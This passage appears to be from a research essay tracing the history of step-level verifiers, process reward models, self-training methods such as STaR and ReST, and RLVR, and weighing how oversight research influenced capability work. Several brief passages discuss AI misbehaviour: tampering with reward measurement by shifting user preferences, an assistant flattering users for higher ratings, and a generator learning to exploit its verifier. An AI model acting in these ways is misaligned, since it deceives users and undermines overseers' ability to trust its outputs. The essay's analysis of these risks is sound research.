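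By 2026, trained verifiers were no longer needed for some of their original uses. In 2023, Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4 could solve 97.0% of GSM8K in one attempt by writing programs. Cobbe's team had found that people still disagreed about the answers to 1.7% of the problems they rechecked, so a verifier could add almost nothing on that benchmark. Developers can also train models on maths and code using only answer keys and tests, but they still need a learned verifier when there is no key or a simple program can't compare answers. For these tasks, researchers have begun to use rewards from language models that reason before they score.

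## Scoring single reasoning steps without an alignment purpose

The verifiers of 2021 learned from one label per solution. If an eight-step solution ends in a wrong answer, the label shows that something went wrong but not where, and the verifier must learn from thousands of such labels which kinds of step cause failure. Machine learning researchers call this the credit-assignment problem. Lightman and colleagues point out that it is worst on hard problems, because most of a model's solutions contain an error somewhere, so another "wrong" label adds little information.

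Labeling every step would solve the problem, but the labels have to come from people or an automated method. Between June 2022 and June 2024, four teams that wanted higher accuracy published ways to score steps without paying people to read them. Two teams that also had safety in mind paid people to read the steps during the same period.

### Three ways to label a step

A customer buys four cinema tickets at $9 and three at $5, and pays with $60. The change is $9, but a model writes:

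1. The first tickets cost 4 × 9 = 36.
2. The others cost 3 × 5 = 15.
3. Together they cost 36 + 15 = 41.
4. The change is 60 − 41 = 19.

A human annotator would mark step 3 as the first mistake. Human labels are usually the most reliable kind, but they are expensive, and labeling advanced mathematics requires annotators who understand it.

Matching compares a solution with others to the same problem that are known to reach the right answer. If the results 36 and 15 appear in those solutions but 41 doesn't, step 3 and every step after it count as wrong. This takes almost no work, but it also marks a correct step as wrong if none of the other solutions include it.

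The remaining method is to sample continuations. A language model, called the completer, takes the solution up to a given step and finishes it several times, and a program compares the final answers with the answer key. Game programmers had long evaluated positions in a similar way, using rollouts. For example, six of eight continuations might succeed after step 2 but only one of eight after step 3, and that one succeeds because it adds the numbers up again.

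| Solution so far | Continuations that succeed | Soft label | Hard label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steps 1 and 2 | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Steps 1 to 3 | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 |

The soft label is the share of continuations that succeed. The hard label is 1 if at least one succeeds and 0 otherwise. Here the soft label drops sharply at the mistake, while the hard label stays at 1 because one continuation happened to recover. The soft label is also flawed, since the first two steps are correct but get only 0.75 because the completer made its own mistakes later.

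Verifiers usually train on these labels with the same kind of loss as the 2021 ranker for equations. That loss also works with fractional labels, so a verifier trained on soft labels learns to predict how often this completer will succeed from a given point. *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Structural Prior Injection* (2025) treats the label as an estimate of a state's value, the quantity that value functions estimate in games. Cobbe and colleagues' token-level verifier learned the same kind of quantity, but its label at each point came from a single continuation, the rest of the solution it was reading.

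### DiVeRSe and matching

*Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier* (Li, Lin and colleagues, June 2022), from Peking University and Microsoft, introduced DiVeRSe. The method sampled 20 solutions from each of five different prompts, scored all 100 with a small verifier, and chose the answer by a vote weighted by those scores.

The step labels came from matching. For arithmetic, the team compared intermediate results, and for other tasks a separate model judged whether two steps meant the same thing. They trained the verifier on

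L = L₀ + αL₁,

where L₀ is the usual loss on the final answer, L₁ is the loss on the step labels and α is a weight between 0 and 0.3.

The abstract reports a rise from 74.4% to 83.2% on GSM8K, but the 74.4% is from a different model, PaLM. The team's other results with OpenAI's code-davinci-002, the strongest generator it used, show how much each part of the method contributed.

| Method | GSM8K |
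| --- | --- |
| Majority voting, one prompt | 76.7% |
| Majority voting, five prompts | 80.0% |
| Weighted voting, no step labels | 82.3% |
| Weighted voting, with step labels | 81.5% |

The step labels lowered accuracy by 0.8 points with the strongest generator. They raised it by 0.3 and 1.3 points with two weaker generators, and by 0.6 to 1.1 points on a set of common-sense questions. Changes this small could be due to chance. The team suggested that the strongest generator already reasoned well enough not to need the labels.

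The labels had a clearer effect on the reasoning. Master's students read solutions to 200 problems. Among solutions with right answers, unnecessary steps appeared in 40% of those picked at random, 31% of those the ordinary verifier chose and 20% of those the step-aware verifier chose. When all the solutions were wrong, the step-aware verifier's choice had more correct steps before its first mistake in 33% of cases and fewer in 17%.

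Li and colleagues said their aim was stronger reasoning. They mentioned that step scores help people see where a solution goes wrong, which an overseer would also want to know, but their review of earlier work includes no alignment research.

### CoRe and tree search

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Math Word Problems via Cooperative Reasoning induced Language Models*, used step scores during generation. Their system, CoRe, appeared in October 2022 and grows a tree of partial solutions by Monte Carlo tree search. After each new piece of text, a step verifier scores the partial solution. The generator then finishes the solution, a path verifier scores the whole, and the search adds

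path score + α × step score

to the record of every node on the way back to the question. The team compared the generator to fast, instinctive human thinking and the verifiers to slow, deliberate thinking, and gave better maths performance as the purpose.

The step verifier was trained without labels for individual steps, despite its name. As in Cobbe and colleagues' work, every token in a solution got the same label, which depended only on the final answer.

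CoRe's models had about 12 billion parameters in total and solved 63.2% of GSM8K, more than Cobbe and colleagues' system, which used two models of 175 billion parameters each. Part of that result came from further training on CoRe's own solutions. Without that training, the path verifier raised accuracy on a set of one-step problems from 59.6% to 80.2%, and the step score added 2.7 points. On MultiArith, a set of multi-step problems, the path verifier raised accuracy from 92.3% to 95.8%, and the step score raised it to 96.8%. The team ran each experiment three times and reported the best result, so gains of one or two points are weak evidence.

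### The two teams that paid for labels

In November 2022, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two kinds of supervision in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. One reason they gave was education, where a student needs correct steps as well as a correct answer. Another was safety, because a system rewarded for results may learn to tamper with how people measure those results. For example, an assistant rewarded for user satisfaction might nudge users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people judge each action on its own merits, later changes in the user don't affect the reward for that action.

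Annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, which gave 9,856 step labels. A verifier trained on these labels chose among 96 solutions and got 14.1% of GSM8K wrong, compared with 14.8% for a verifier trained on final answers. Among the chosen solutions that reached the right answer, 3.5% contained faulty reasoning with the step-trained verifier and 4.4% with the answer-trained one. Both differences are small given the noise in the ratings. The team also tried DiVeRSe's matched labels, but the error rate was 15.9%, slightly worse than with no step labels.

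The verifier trained on final answers agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77% of the time. The team suspected that recognising a correct step is easier to learn than working out the answer. They warned that this might not hold in subjects other than maths, where bad reasoning is less likely to lead to a wrong result.

Lightman and colleagues collected far more labels. In May 2023 they released PRM800K, with about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 MATH problems. To get more from each label, they mainly showed annotators wrong solutions that the current verifier had rated highly. Their best verifier picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for an outcome verifier and 61.3% for majority voting.

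The two verifiers had trained on different solutions, so the difference between them couldn't be attributed to the labels alone. In a second experiment, the team used the large verifier to label solutions for training smaller verifiers, and changed only the kind of label. Step labels gave better results than outcome labels at every amount of data. A small number of step labels did about as well as a large number of outcome labels, which may explain why the DeepMind team had found so little difference.

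Safer methods often reduce performance somewhat, which is known as an alignment tax. Lightman and colleagues wrote that step supervision has a negative alignment tax, meaning that it improves performance, so developers might adopt it for that reason and get the safety benefit as well. A reader of their announcement objected on LessWrong that the experiments measured only capability and that the safety case rested on an analogy. The objection is fair, because the experiments didn't test whether step labels reduce tampering or deception.

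### Math-Shepherd

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, December 2023) replaced human labels with labels derived from continuations. The team, which included researchers from Peking University and the AI company DeepSeek, defined a step's quality as "its potential to deduce the correct answer" and credited the idea to Monte Carlo tree search. A 7-billion-parameter model completed each partial solution eight times. The team used hard labels, which fitted a standard training pipeline, and labelled about 440,000 solutions.

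The verifier then chose among 256 solutions to each of the 500 MATH problems that Lightman and colleagues had held out. "With voting" means that the verifier's scores weighted the votes.

| Generator | Majority voting | Outcome verifier with voting | Math-Shepherd | Math-Shepherd with voting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA2-70B | 39.4% | 42.0% | 44.5% | 45.2% |
| LLemma-34B | 44.2% | 45.4% | 46.0% | 47.3% |
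| DeepSeek-67B | 45.4% | 47.0% | 47.0% | 48.1% |

When both verifiers used voting, the step labels added between 1.1 and 3.2 points. On GSM8K, where both nearly always did better without voting, Math-Shepherd scored 0.7 to 1.4 points higher than the other verifier.

The team also used the verifier in reinforcement learning to reward the model after each step. This raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH and from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K, counting only its single best guess on each problem. Training with an outcome verifier, which gave one reward at the end, raised accuracy to 31.3% and 81.8%, so more than half of the improvement didn't depend on step scores.

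After this training, choosing solutions by Math-Shepherd's score alone was less accurate than majority voting on the MATH problems (41.1% against 42.3%), although it had been more accurate before. The team thought the verifier was no longer good enough for the stronger generator. Training may also have taught the generator to write solutions that the verifier overrates. Either would make it harder to supervise an improving model with a fixed verifier.

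To check the labels, the team annotated 160 steps by hand. Hard labels from four continuations were right for 86% of the steps with a large completer and 85% with a smaller one, while DiVeRSe's number matching was right for 75%. Using more than four continuations made the hard labels worse. This can happen because more continuations give the completer more chances to recover from a mistake. If it recovers from a certain mistake one time in eight, the hard label marks that mistake as correct 41% of the time with four continuations, 66% with eight and almost always with 64.

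### OmegaPRM

Finishing every solution eight times from every step takes a lot of computing. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, June 2024) presented OmegaPRM, a method that takes less. The team, at Google and Google DeepMind, used binary search to find the first mistake in a wrong solution, testing the midpoint with eight continuations. If any succeeded, the team searched the second half next, and otherwise the first half. For a solution in 16 pieces, this takes four tests, or 32 continuations instead of 128.

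In the cinema example, six continuations succeed after step 2, so the search moves to the second half. One continuation succeeds after step 3, so the search treats that step as correct and marks step 4 as the first error, although step 4 only carries forward the mistake in step 3. Soft labels limit the effect of this mislabelling, because step 3 still gets a training target of 0.125.

OmegaPRM also kept its continuations in a tree and reused them. To choose which wrong continuation to examine next, it combined a bonus for rarely visited points with the score

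Q = 0.5^(1 − m) × 0.9^(length / 500),

where m is the soft label at the point where the continuation began and length is in tokens. A wrong continuation of 100 tokens scores 0.82 if it began after step 2 of the cinema problem and 0.53 if it began after step 3. The search therefore prefers mistakes that the model usually avoids, which the team expected to be the most useful for training.

With the same computing budget, the team collected 15 million labels this way, compared with 200,000 by labelling every step in turn. They trained on 1.5 million. The abstract reports that Gemini Pro's score on the 500 MATH problems rose from 51% to 69.4%, but most of that gain comes from drawing 64 samples and voting on the answer.

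| Method, with 64 samples | Gemini Pro | Gemma 2 27B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority voting | 67.2% | 54.7% |
| Weighted by a verifier trained on Math-Shepherd's data | 67.2% | 57.4% |
| Weighted by a verifier trained on PRM800K | 67.6% | 57.2% |
| Weighted by OmegaPRM | 69.4% | 58.2% |

For Gemini Pro, OmegaPRM's verifier added 2.2 points, or 11 problems out of 500. It did better than the verifier trained on PRM800K's human labels, but those labels are for another model's solutions, so this doesn't show that automatic labels are more accurate than human ones.

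A verifier trained on soft labels classified 70.1% of test steps correctly, compared with 63.3% for one trained on hard labels. Math-Shepherd had found no clear difference between the two kinds of label, but it compared them by how well the verifier chose final solutions. The Google team wanted better maths reasoning at lower cost and gave no safety reason. It also noted that the method needs known answers, which limits its use on open-ended tasks.

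### What continuation labels get wrong

*SCAN* (2025) criticises continuation labels because a verifier trained on them estimates how likely the completer is to reach the answer rather than whether the step is correct, and because the completer makes mistakes.

Correct steps can therefore get bad labels. *GenPRM* (2025) notes that on hard problems the completer often fails even after a correct step. If it succeeds 5% of the time, all eight continuations will fail in about two cases out of three. GenPRM's developers varied the number of continuations with problem difficulty. They also dropped any problem for which 2,048 samples included no correct solution, so the hardest problems, where people most need help with checking, supplied no labels.

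Wrong steps can get good labels too, and Math-Shepherd's showcase example appears to contain one. The exam question describes a sequence that starts at 18 and changes by the same amount d each time, and whose first six terms have the same sum as its first seven. The solution that the verifier picked, as printed in the paper, gives the sum of the first six terms as 108 + 30d, when it should be 108 + 15d. The error doesn't affect the answer, because the seventh term must be 0 whatever the first six add up to, and the solution correctly finds that d = −3. Math-Shepherd gave the faulty step 0.85, which is reasonable as a forecast of success, although a teacher would mark the step wrong.

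Chance adds further errors. If the true success rate is 0.75, exactly six of eight continuations succeed only 31% of the time, and all eight succeed 10% of the time. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) objects that standard training treats the observed share of successes as the true rate. It proposes treating the result as a count of successes in a known number of trials, so that a verifier can account for how little evidence a label rests on. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) keeps soft labels and argues that uncertain ones, near 0.5, affect training less anyway.

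Another approach rewards each step according to how it changes the chance of success. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) describes an earlier method of this kind, process advantage verifiers, which adds the progress that a second model makes from one step to the next. In the cinema example, the chance falls by 0.625 at step 3, which identifies the mistake. This approach would miss the harmless slip in the exam solution, because the slip hardly changes the chance of success.

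*Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that existing step-level verifiers usually fail to generalise to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that finding the first error in a reasoning chain is still difficult. Its solution is to build chains with deliberate errors and use symbolic checks to confirm where each error lies, so the labels don't depend on how a model completes the solution.

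A more basic objection for oversight is that continuation labels get all their information from results, even though they look like step supervision. Uesato and colleagues wanted people to judge steps so that the reward would not depend on results. Suppose an assistant flatters a user, and flattered users give higher ratings. Continuations after the flattery would end in high ratings, so the flattery would get a good label, whereas a person judging that step could mark it down.

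### Who borrowed from whom

DiVeRSe appeared five months before the DeepMind comparison and CoRe one month before, so neither could have taken step scoring from it. Ought published its argument for supervising process in April 2022, two months before DiVeRSe, but nothing in either capability paper suggests that it drew on the argument. The DeepMind team, however, took a good deal from capability research.

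| Work | Taken from Uesato or Lightman | Taken from capability research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uesato and colleagues | | GSM8K and the outcome verifier, weighted voting, expert iteration |
| Lightman and colleagues | The comparison of step and outcome labels | The outcome verifier |
| Math-Shepherd | The same comparison, the 500 test problems, PRM800K as a baseline | Continuations from tree search, weighted voting from DiVeRSe |
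| OmegaPRM | Stopping at the first mistake, preferring convincing wrong solutions, the test problems, PRM800K as a baseline | Continuation labels from Math-Shepherd, tree search from AlphaGo |

Both later capability teams trained their own verifiers on automatic labels and used PRM800K for comparison. They said they wanted to solve the problem of how much human labels cost, citing Uesato and Lightman. Newer projects often build on capability work. GenPRM, for instance, follows Math-Shepherd's method for estimating step quality.

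Recent papers tend to begin the history with the human labels. *PRO-Step* (2026) credits Lightman and colleagues with first showing that checking steps improves mathematical reasoning, and *MM-PRM* (2025) gives PRM800K as an example of the earliest efforts to label steps. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) cites Uesato and Lightman for the gains and presents automatic labelling as later work. All three omit the automatic labels that DiVeRSe used in 2022. Capability researchers regarded Lightman's OpenAI result as capability progress. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) lists it among techniques that improve finished models and puts the gain over outcome supervision at about 8%.

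DiVeRSe shows that capability researchers would have scored steps without any help from oversight research. But its step labels barely changed accuracy, so other teams had little reason to continue. Lightman and colleagues gave them a reason by showing a large gain on hard problems, and Math-Shepherd followed seven months later. Safety-minded work more plausibly influenced capability research here than in game search or theorem proving.

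The two papers that used human labels probably still only made continuation labels arrive sooner, perhaps by a year. DiVeRSe and Math-Shepherd came partly from the same laboratory at Peking University, and both list an author named Yifei Li, so people who already knew how to label steps automatically were well placed to try again. They could borrow the idea of continuations from tree search, and MATH offered problems with known answers. Only part of that year would count as an effect of oversight research, because Lightman's team was also trying to make models better at maths.

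## Training a model on its own correct reasoning

A team with an answer key can also use it for bootstrapping, which means training the generator on its own correct solutions. OpenAI did this with GPT-f's formal proofs in 2020. In 2022 a method called STaR did it for reasoning in ordinary language, and by 2025 developers were using the same answer check as the reward in reinforcement learning. Like any outcome label, the check accepts bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

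### Learning from one's own labels

In self-training, a model labels new data and then trains on its own labels. The model can learn its own mistakes, so the method needs a way to filter them out.

Yarowsky (1995), in *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods*, trained a classifier on its own confident labels to tell apart the senses of ambiguous words, such as "plant" (a living thing or a factory). He started with 7,538 unlabelled uses of "plant". He labelled those near the word "life" as living things and those near "manufacturing" as factories, which covered about 2% of the uses. A simple classifier trained on these examples found more clues, such as "animal" and "equipment". The classifier then labelled the uses it was confident about and was trained again on the larger set. If its confidence in a label later fell too low, the example went back into the unlabelled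 pool.

Writers rarely use a word in two senses in the same text, so Yarowsky's program could also correct a label that disagreed with the rest of a document. Across twelve words, self-training averaged 96.5% accuracy, compared with 96.1% for a classifier trained on hand-labelled examples. But that classifier didn't use the rest of the document, and self-training averaged 95.5% when it didn't either. Self-training could also fail if the starting clues were poor. With only two starting words, its accuracy on "sake" (benefit or the drink) was 59.6%, while always guessing the more common sense would have scored 82.8%.

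Most earlier attempts at self-training in parsing had failed. In *Effective Self-Training for Parsing*, McClosky, Charniak and Johnson (2006) showed that the result depended heavily on how the training trees were chosen. They ran Charniak and Johnson's parser on unlabelled news articles and retrained it on the output. Training on the parser's first choices lowered its F-score slightly, from 90.3% to about 90%. Training on the trees that the reranker chose from the parser's candidates raised it to as much as 91.0%.

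On the final test, the retrained parser scored 91.0% by itself, up from 89.7% and close to the 91.3% that the old parser reached with the reranker. Retraining had given the parser most of the reranker's benefit. Adding the reranker to the retrained parser raised the score to 92.1%.

### Programs that return the right answer

Semantic parsing means translating a question into a program that a computer can run on a database. Having people write these programs for training is expensive, and collecting questions with their answers is much cheaper. By 2011 researchers were training semantic parsers on questions and answers alone.

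*Neural Symbolic Machines* (Liang, Berant and colleagues, 2016) used this method to train a neural network to answer questions from Freebase, a large database of facts. For each question, the system searched for programs, ran them and compared the results with the known answer. It kept the best-scoring program, or the shortest if several tied, and trained the network to write it. If no program scored above zero, the system left the question out. The improved network then found better programs in the next round.

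The team described a problem that recurred in later work, which is that some programs are "spurious", meaning they return the right answer for the wrong reason. If a question asks where somebody died, and that person died in the town where they were born, a program that looks up their place of birth returns the right answer, and the network learns to look up the wrong property. A network trained only on successes also had trouble distinguishing related properties, such as a person's parents and siblings.

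Liang and colleagues turned to REINFORCE to address both problems, rewarding each program according to its answer. REINFORCE alone scored only 47.8% on the validation questions, because an untrained network hardly ever writes a program that earns a reward. Imitating the best programs scored 60.1%. A system that combined the two methods scored 67.2% by always giving the best program found so far at least a tenth of the weight. On the test questions, the combined system scored 69.0%, compared with 66.8% for the best earlier system trained on answers and 71.7% for the same earlier system trained on hand-written programs.

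By 2016, a capability team had trained a network on its own successful outputs and also used the answer check as a reward. The team's stated reason was the cost of annotation.

### STaR

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the same loop to rationales, the written reasoning a language model produces before its answer. The method needed a set of questions with known answers and about ten worked examples.

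1. The model sees the worked examples and writes a rationale and an answer for every training question.
2. The system keeps the rationales that end in the right answer.
3. Where the model failed, the system shows it the right answer as a hint and asks for a new rationale. If this one ends in the right answer, the system keeps it but removes the hint, as if the model had worked unaided.
4. The system trains the original model on everything it kept, and the new model starts again at step 1.

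The question in one of the worked examples is where you put your grapes just before checking out. Given the hint that the answer is "grocery cart", the model only has to explain why a cart makes sense. Restarting from the original model in step 4 was meant to prevent overfitting.

The team used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The table shows results on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five answer options each.

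| Model | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-J, shown worked examples but not trained | 36.6% |
| GPT-J, trained to give answers without reasoning | 60.0% |
| GPT-J with STaR, no hints | 68.8% |
| GPT-J with STaR | 72.5% |
| GPT-3, trained to give answers without reasoning | 73.0% |

GPT-3 is about 30 times larger than GPT-J, but it performed practically the same as GPT-J with STaR, with a gap of about six questions out of 1,221. Because GPT-3 answered without reasoning, this shows that reasoning can make up for size on this test. It doesn't show that a small model with STaR matches a large one that also reasons. The team also reported the best result it saw, which slightly overstates STaR's performance.

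Part of the gain came from keeping the worked examples in the prompt during training. Without those examples or hints, STaR scored 60.9%, barely more than a model trained on answers alone.

STaR reached 89.5% accuracy on sums of up to five digits after 16 rounds, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without worked steps. Hints helped most at the start, and after one round with them, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32%. Without hints, the model mostly had to master sums of one length before it made progress on the next.

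School maths was much harder for STaR. It scored 10.7% on GSM8K, compared with 5.8% for training on answers alone, and the hints made little difference. A year earlier, Cobbe and colleagues had solved over a third of these problems with a model of the same size, but they trained it on human-written solutions and used a verifier to choose among samples.

Zelikman and colleagues wanted rationales without paying people to write them. They named expert iteration as an inspiration for their method, STaR, which uses an answer check in place of the expert. They also cited the OpenAI provers, but no alignment research. They believed STaR was the first technique that let a pretrained language model repeatedly improve itself by training on its own reasoning. GPT-f had come close in 2020, but it needed a proof checker and a value function.

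### The link to reinforcement learning

Keeping the right solutions and imitating them is approximately a form of reinforcement learning, and a short derivation shows why. Let p(s) be the probability that the model writes solution s to a question, and let R(s) be 1 if its answer is right and 0 if not. The expected reward is

J = Σ p(s) R(s), summed over all possible solutions.

Training changes p but not R, so the gradient of J, the direction that raises it fastest, is Σ R(s) ∇p(s). By the rule for differentiating a logarithm, ∇p(s) = p(s) ∇log p(s), which gives

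∇J = Σ p(s) R(s) ∇log p(s).

This is an average over the model's own solutions, so a team can estimate it by sampling. Wrong solutions have R = 0 and drop out, which leaves the gradient for ordinary training on the correct ones. Policy gradient methods follow such an estimate. STaR only approximates a policy gradient method, because it takes the model's most probable solution instead of a random sample and makes many training steps before sampling again.

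Wrong solutions can also affect training if the reward is measured against a baseline, as in Liang and colleagues' version of REINFORCE. Suppose two of eight solutions are right and the baseline is the average reward, 0.25. Each right solution gets a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, so training makes the wrong ones less likely. Averaged over many samples, this pushes the model in the same direction as training without a baseline, but the estimate is less noisy.

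### Where the answer check fails

If all eight solutions are wrong, every weight is zero with or without a baseline, and the model learns nothing from that problem. More attempts help only if the model can sometimes solve it. Zelikman and colleagues found that GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not begin improving this way even on arithmetic.

Hints get around this, but they weaken the check, because a model that has seen the answer can reach it without sound reasoning. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) reported in *Beyond Human Data* that, in early tests, hints substantially increased the number of solutions with right answers but wrong reasoning.

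Bad reasoning also gets through without hints. Some of STaR's rationales were circular, stating that the answer must have a certain property and that one option is correct because it has that property, without explaining why it does. When the team sampled more randomly to collect more solutions, more of the solutions reached the right answer by luck. In arithmetic, the written working gradually became meaningless and the model stopped improving.

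How many lucky guesses end up in the training data depends on the type of question. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 40% of questions and guesses at random on the rest.

| Type of answer | Chance that a guess is right | Share of kept solutions that are guesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A whole number from 1 to 100 | 1% | 1.5% |
| One of five options | 20% | 23% |
| Yes or no | 50% | 43% |

Zelikman and colleagues listed yes-or-no questions as a limitation for this reason, and called the filtering of bad reasoning an open problem.

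Self-training can also make a model's solutions less varied. Suppose a common method solves a problem in 30% of samples, a rarer one solves it in 3%, and the other 67% fail. With unlimited samples, filtering out the failures would keep the two methods in the same ten-to-one ratio, and the rarer one would rise from 3% of the samples to 9% of the training data. But a batch of 16 samples has a 61% chance of missing the rarer method, and STaR, which takes only the most probable solution, would never include it. Once a method disappears from the samples, the loop has no way to bring it back.

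Losing a rarer solution method matters if only that method can solve another problem, and it makes best-of-N less useful. But training doesn't always cause this loss. Singh and colleagues sampled many solutions per problem, and their training improved both coverage (pass@k) and majority voting.

### Four successors

Several teams soon changed parts of the STaR loop. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) and reinforced self-training (ReST) both appeared in August 2023. Singh and colleagues at Google DeepMind simplified ReST into ReST-EM that December, and Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues presented *V-STaR* in February 2024.

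| Method | Solutions per problem in each round | Rounds | Main change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STaR | One, and another with a hint if it fails | Many | |
| RFT | Many | One | Random samples instead of hints, added to human-written solutions |
| ReST | Many | Several | Graded scores with a rising threshold; continues from the last model |
| ReST-EM | Many | Several | Random samples instead of hints; used on larger models |
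| V-STaR | 16 | Three | Wrong solutions help to train a verifier |

The "EM" in ReST-EM stands for expectation-maximisation, a standard method for fitting models with hidden variables. Here the hidden variable is a correct solution. The first step collects correct solutions in proportion to how often the model writes them, and the second trains the model to match that collection. ReST-EM keeps the model that produces the samples fixed for a whole round, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning keeps updating it. Keeping it fixed takes less compute with large models.

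Google's PaLM 2 models improved more at competition maths and programming when trained on their own filtered solutions than on human-written ones. One likely reason is that a model can supply many different solutions to each problem. The gains shrank after a couple of rounds. The team thought this might be overfitting, since it had only 7,500 maths problems and 2,342 programming problems. Restarting from the original model each round did about as well on the trained task as continuing from the previous round's model, and much better on other tasks. *AdaSTaR* (2025) lists several later methods that still continue from the previous round's model.

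Singh and colleagues also mention a 2022 project that replaced the answer key with majority voting. This lets a model train on questions without known answers, but it also trains the model on any wrong answer that wins the vote.

V-STaR addressed the waste of wrong solutions. Hosseini and colleagues trained the generator on right solutions as before, but they also used the wrong ones to train a verifier. For each problem, they paired every right solution with every wrong one. Ten right and six wrong solutions give 60 pairs. The loss for each pair was

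log(1 + e^(−M)),

where M is the verifier's score for the right solution minus its score for the wrong one. Charniak and Johnson's parse reranker had used the same form in 2005. The score r(s) is a constant times log [V(s) / G(s)], where V(s) is the probability that the verifier gives the solution and G(s) the probability from the model it started as. The method, direct preference optimisation, was designed for training on human preferences. In this case the answer key supplied the preferences.

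Human-written solutions also counted as right. If all 16 samples failed, the verifier could therefore still learn from 16 pairs.

The V-STaR abstract reports gains of 4 to 17 percentage points over existing methods. Some of the gain came from sampling more, because V-STaR chose among 64 solutions while the self-training methods it was compared with answered once. V-STaR also beat a verifier trained on the same number of solutions from a single round, which is a fairer comparison because both verifiers chose among 64 solutions. This result suggests that wrong solutions from better generators make better training data. V-STaR's lead over majority voting began to shrink beyond 64 solutions, a milder form of the decline that Cobbe and colleagues had reported.

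The team also tried using the verifier to choose which correct solutions the generator trained on. In principle this could filter out solutions that were correct by luck, but it brought no substantial gain on the one programming benchmark they tested. The verifier was trained only on whether programs passed their tests, so its scores may have carried little information about how they passed.

### The answer check as a reward

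Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, uses the answer check directly as the reward. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which the model writes its reasoning and puts its final answer in a marked box, and a program compares that answer with the key. Training maximises J, the same expected reward as in STaR. For programming, unit tests replace the key.

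Unlike STaR, RLVR samples from the latest version of the model throughout training and usually penalizes failed solutions. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, samples a group of solutions to each problem and compares each solution's reward with the group's average, as in the example with eight solutions.

*Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces RLVR to two 2024 projects, DeepSeekMath, where GRPO first appeared, and Tülu 3, a family of openly released models. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used RLVR to train DeepSeek-R1. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a base model, which had only learned to predict text, and the model developed reasoning habits that no one had programmed in.

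The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents STaR and the verifiers of Cobbe and colleagues as forerunners of this approach. *Neural Symbolic Machines* is arguably a closer one, since it already used reinforcement learning with a reward for right answers, but it lacked a pretrained model strong enough to find right answers often.

Oversight research therefore probably had little effect on the idea of rewarding right answers, but it may have had more effect on how quickly developers could use it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which grew partly out of alignment research, had made reinforcement learning a routine stage in training large language models. GRPO is a variant of PPO, an algorithm often used for that stage, and RLVR mainly replaces the learned model of human preferences with a rule. But PPO was a general-purpose algorithm, and researchers had already applied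 reinforcement learning to program-writing models without human feedback, so any delay without reinforcement learning from human feedback might have been short.

Like STaR, RLVR checks a model's final answer but not its reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) proposes two tests of that reasoning. The first, for causal importance, cuts the written reasoning short at various points and measures how much the model's answer changes. If the answer stays the same with most of the reasoning removed, the reasoning probably didn't produce it. The second, for verifiability, checks whether a separate verifier can reach the answer from the reasoning alone. As the title states, training on outcomes guarantees neither property, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to supervise a model by reading its reasoning.

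### New ability or better aim

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR teaches a model anything new. One side argues that it mostly makes the model more likely to use abilities it already has. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets out the theoretical case for this view, which is that the model learns only from solutions it samples, so if it can't produce a correct one, it never receives a reward.

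*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites findings that base models can already backtrack and check their work, and that training mainly teaches them when to do so. It also cites a result that starting a Qwen3 model's response with a short cue such as "Alright" recovers much of the gain from reinforcement learning. A cue that short can't supply mathematical knowledge, so that part of the gain must come from abilities the model already had. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) likewise cites evidence that RLVR activates or rearranges latent abilities more than it adds knowledge.

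By contrast, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* argues that RLVR improves small steps the model can already do sometimes, and that the model can then combine them into long solutions it could not produce before. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, independently. It solves the problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If training on easier problems raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it solves the problem 35% of the time.

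| Attempts | Base model solves it at least once | Trained model solves it at least once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1% | 35% |
| 100 | 9% | Almost 100% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

The trained model seems to have gained an ability if the base model gets 100 attempts at a problem, but seems only to have become more reliable if the base model gets 10,000. Part of the dispute is therefore about how many attempts a base model should get before it is judged unable to solve a problem. A better test would use problems whose solutions the base model practically never produces, but even a model that is fairly good at each step will look incapable if the problem has enough steps.

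A trained model could also do worse than its base model over many attempts, if training has removed a rare method that some problems need. That would be good evidence of concentration, though a model could lose some methods and still gain others. In October 2026, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* still described whether RL adds new abilities as an open question.

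## What near-simultaneous invention can show about counterfactual impact

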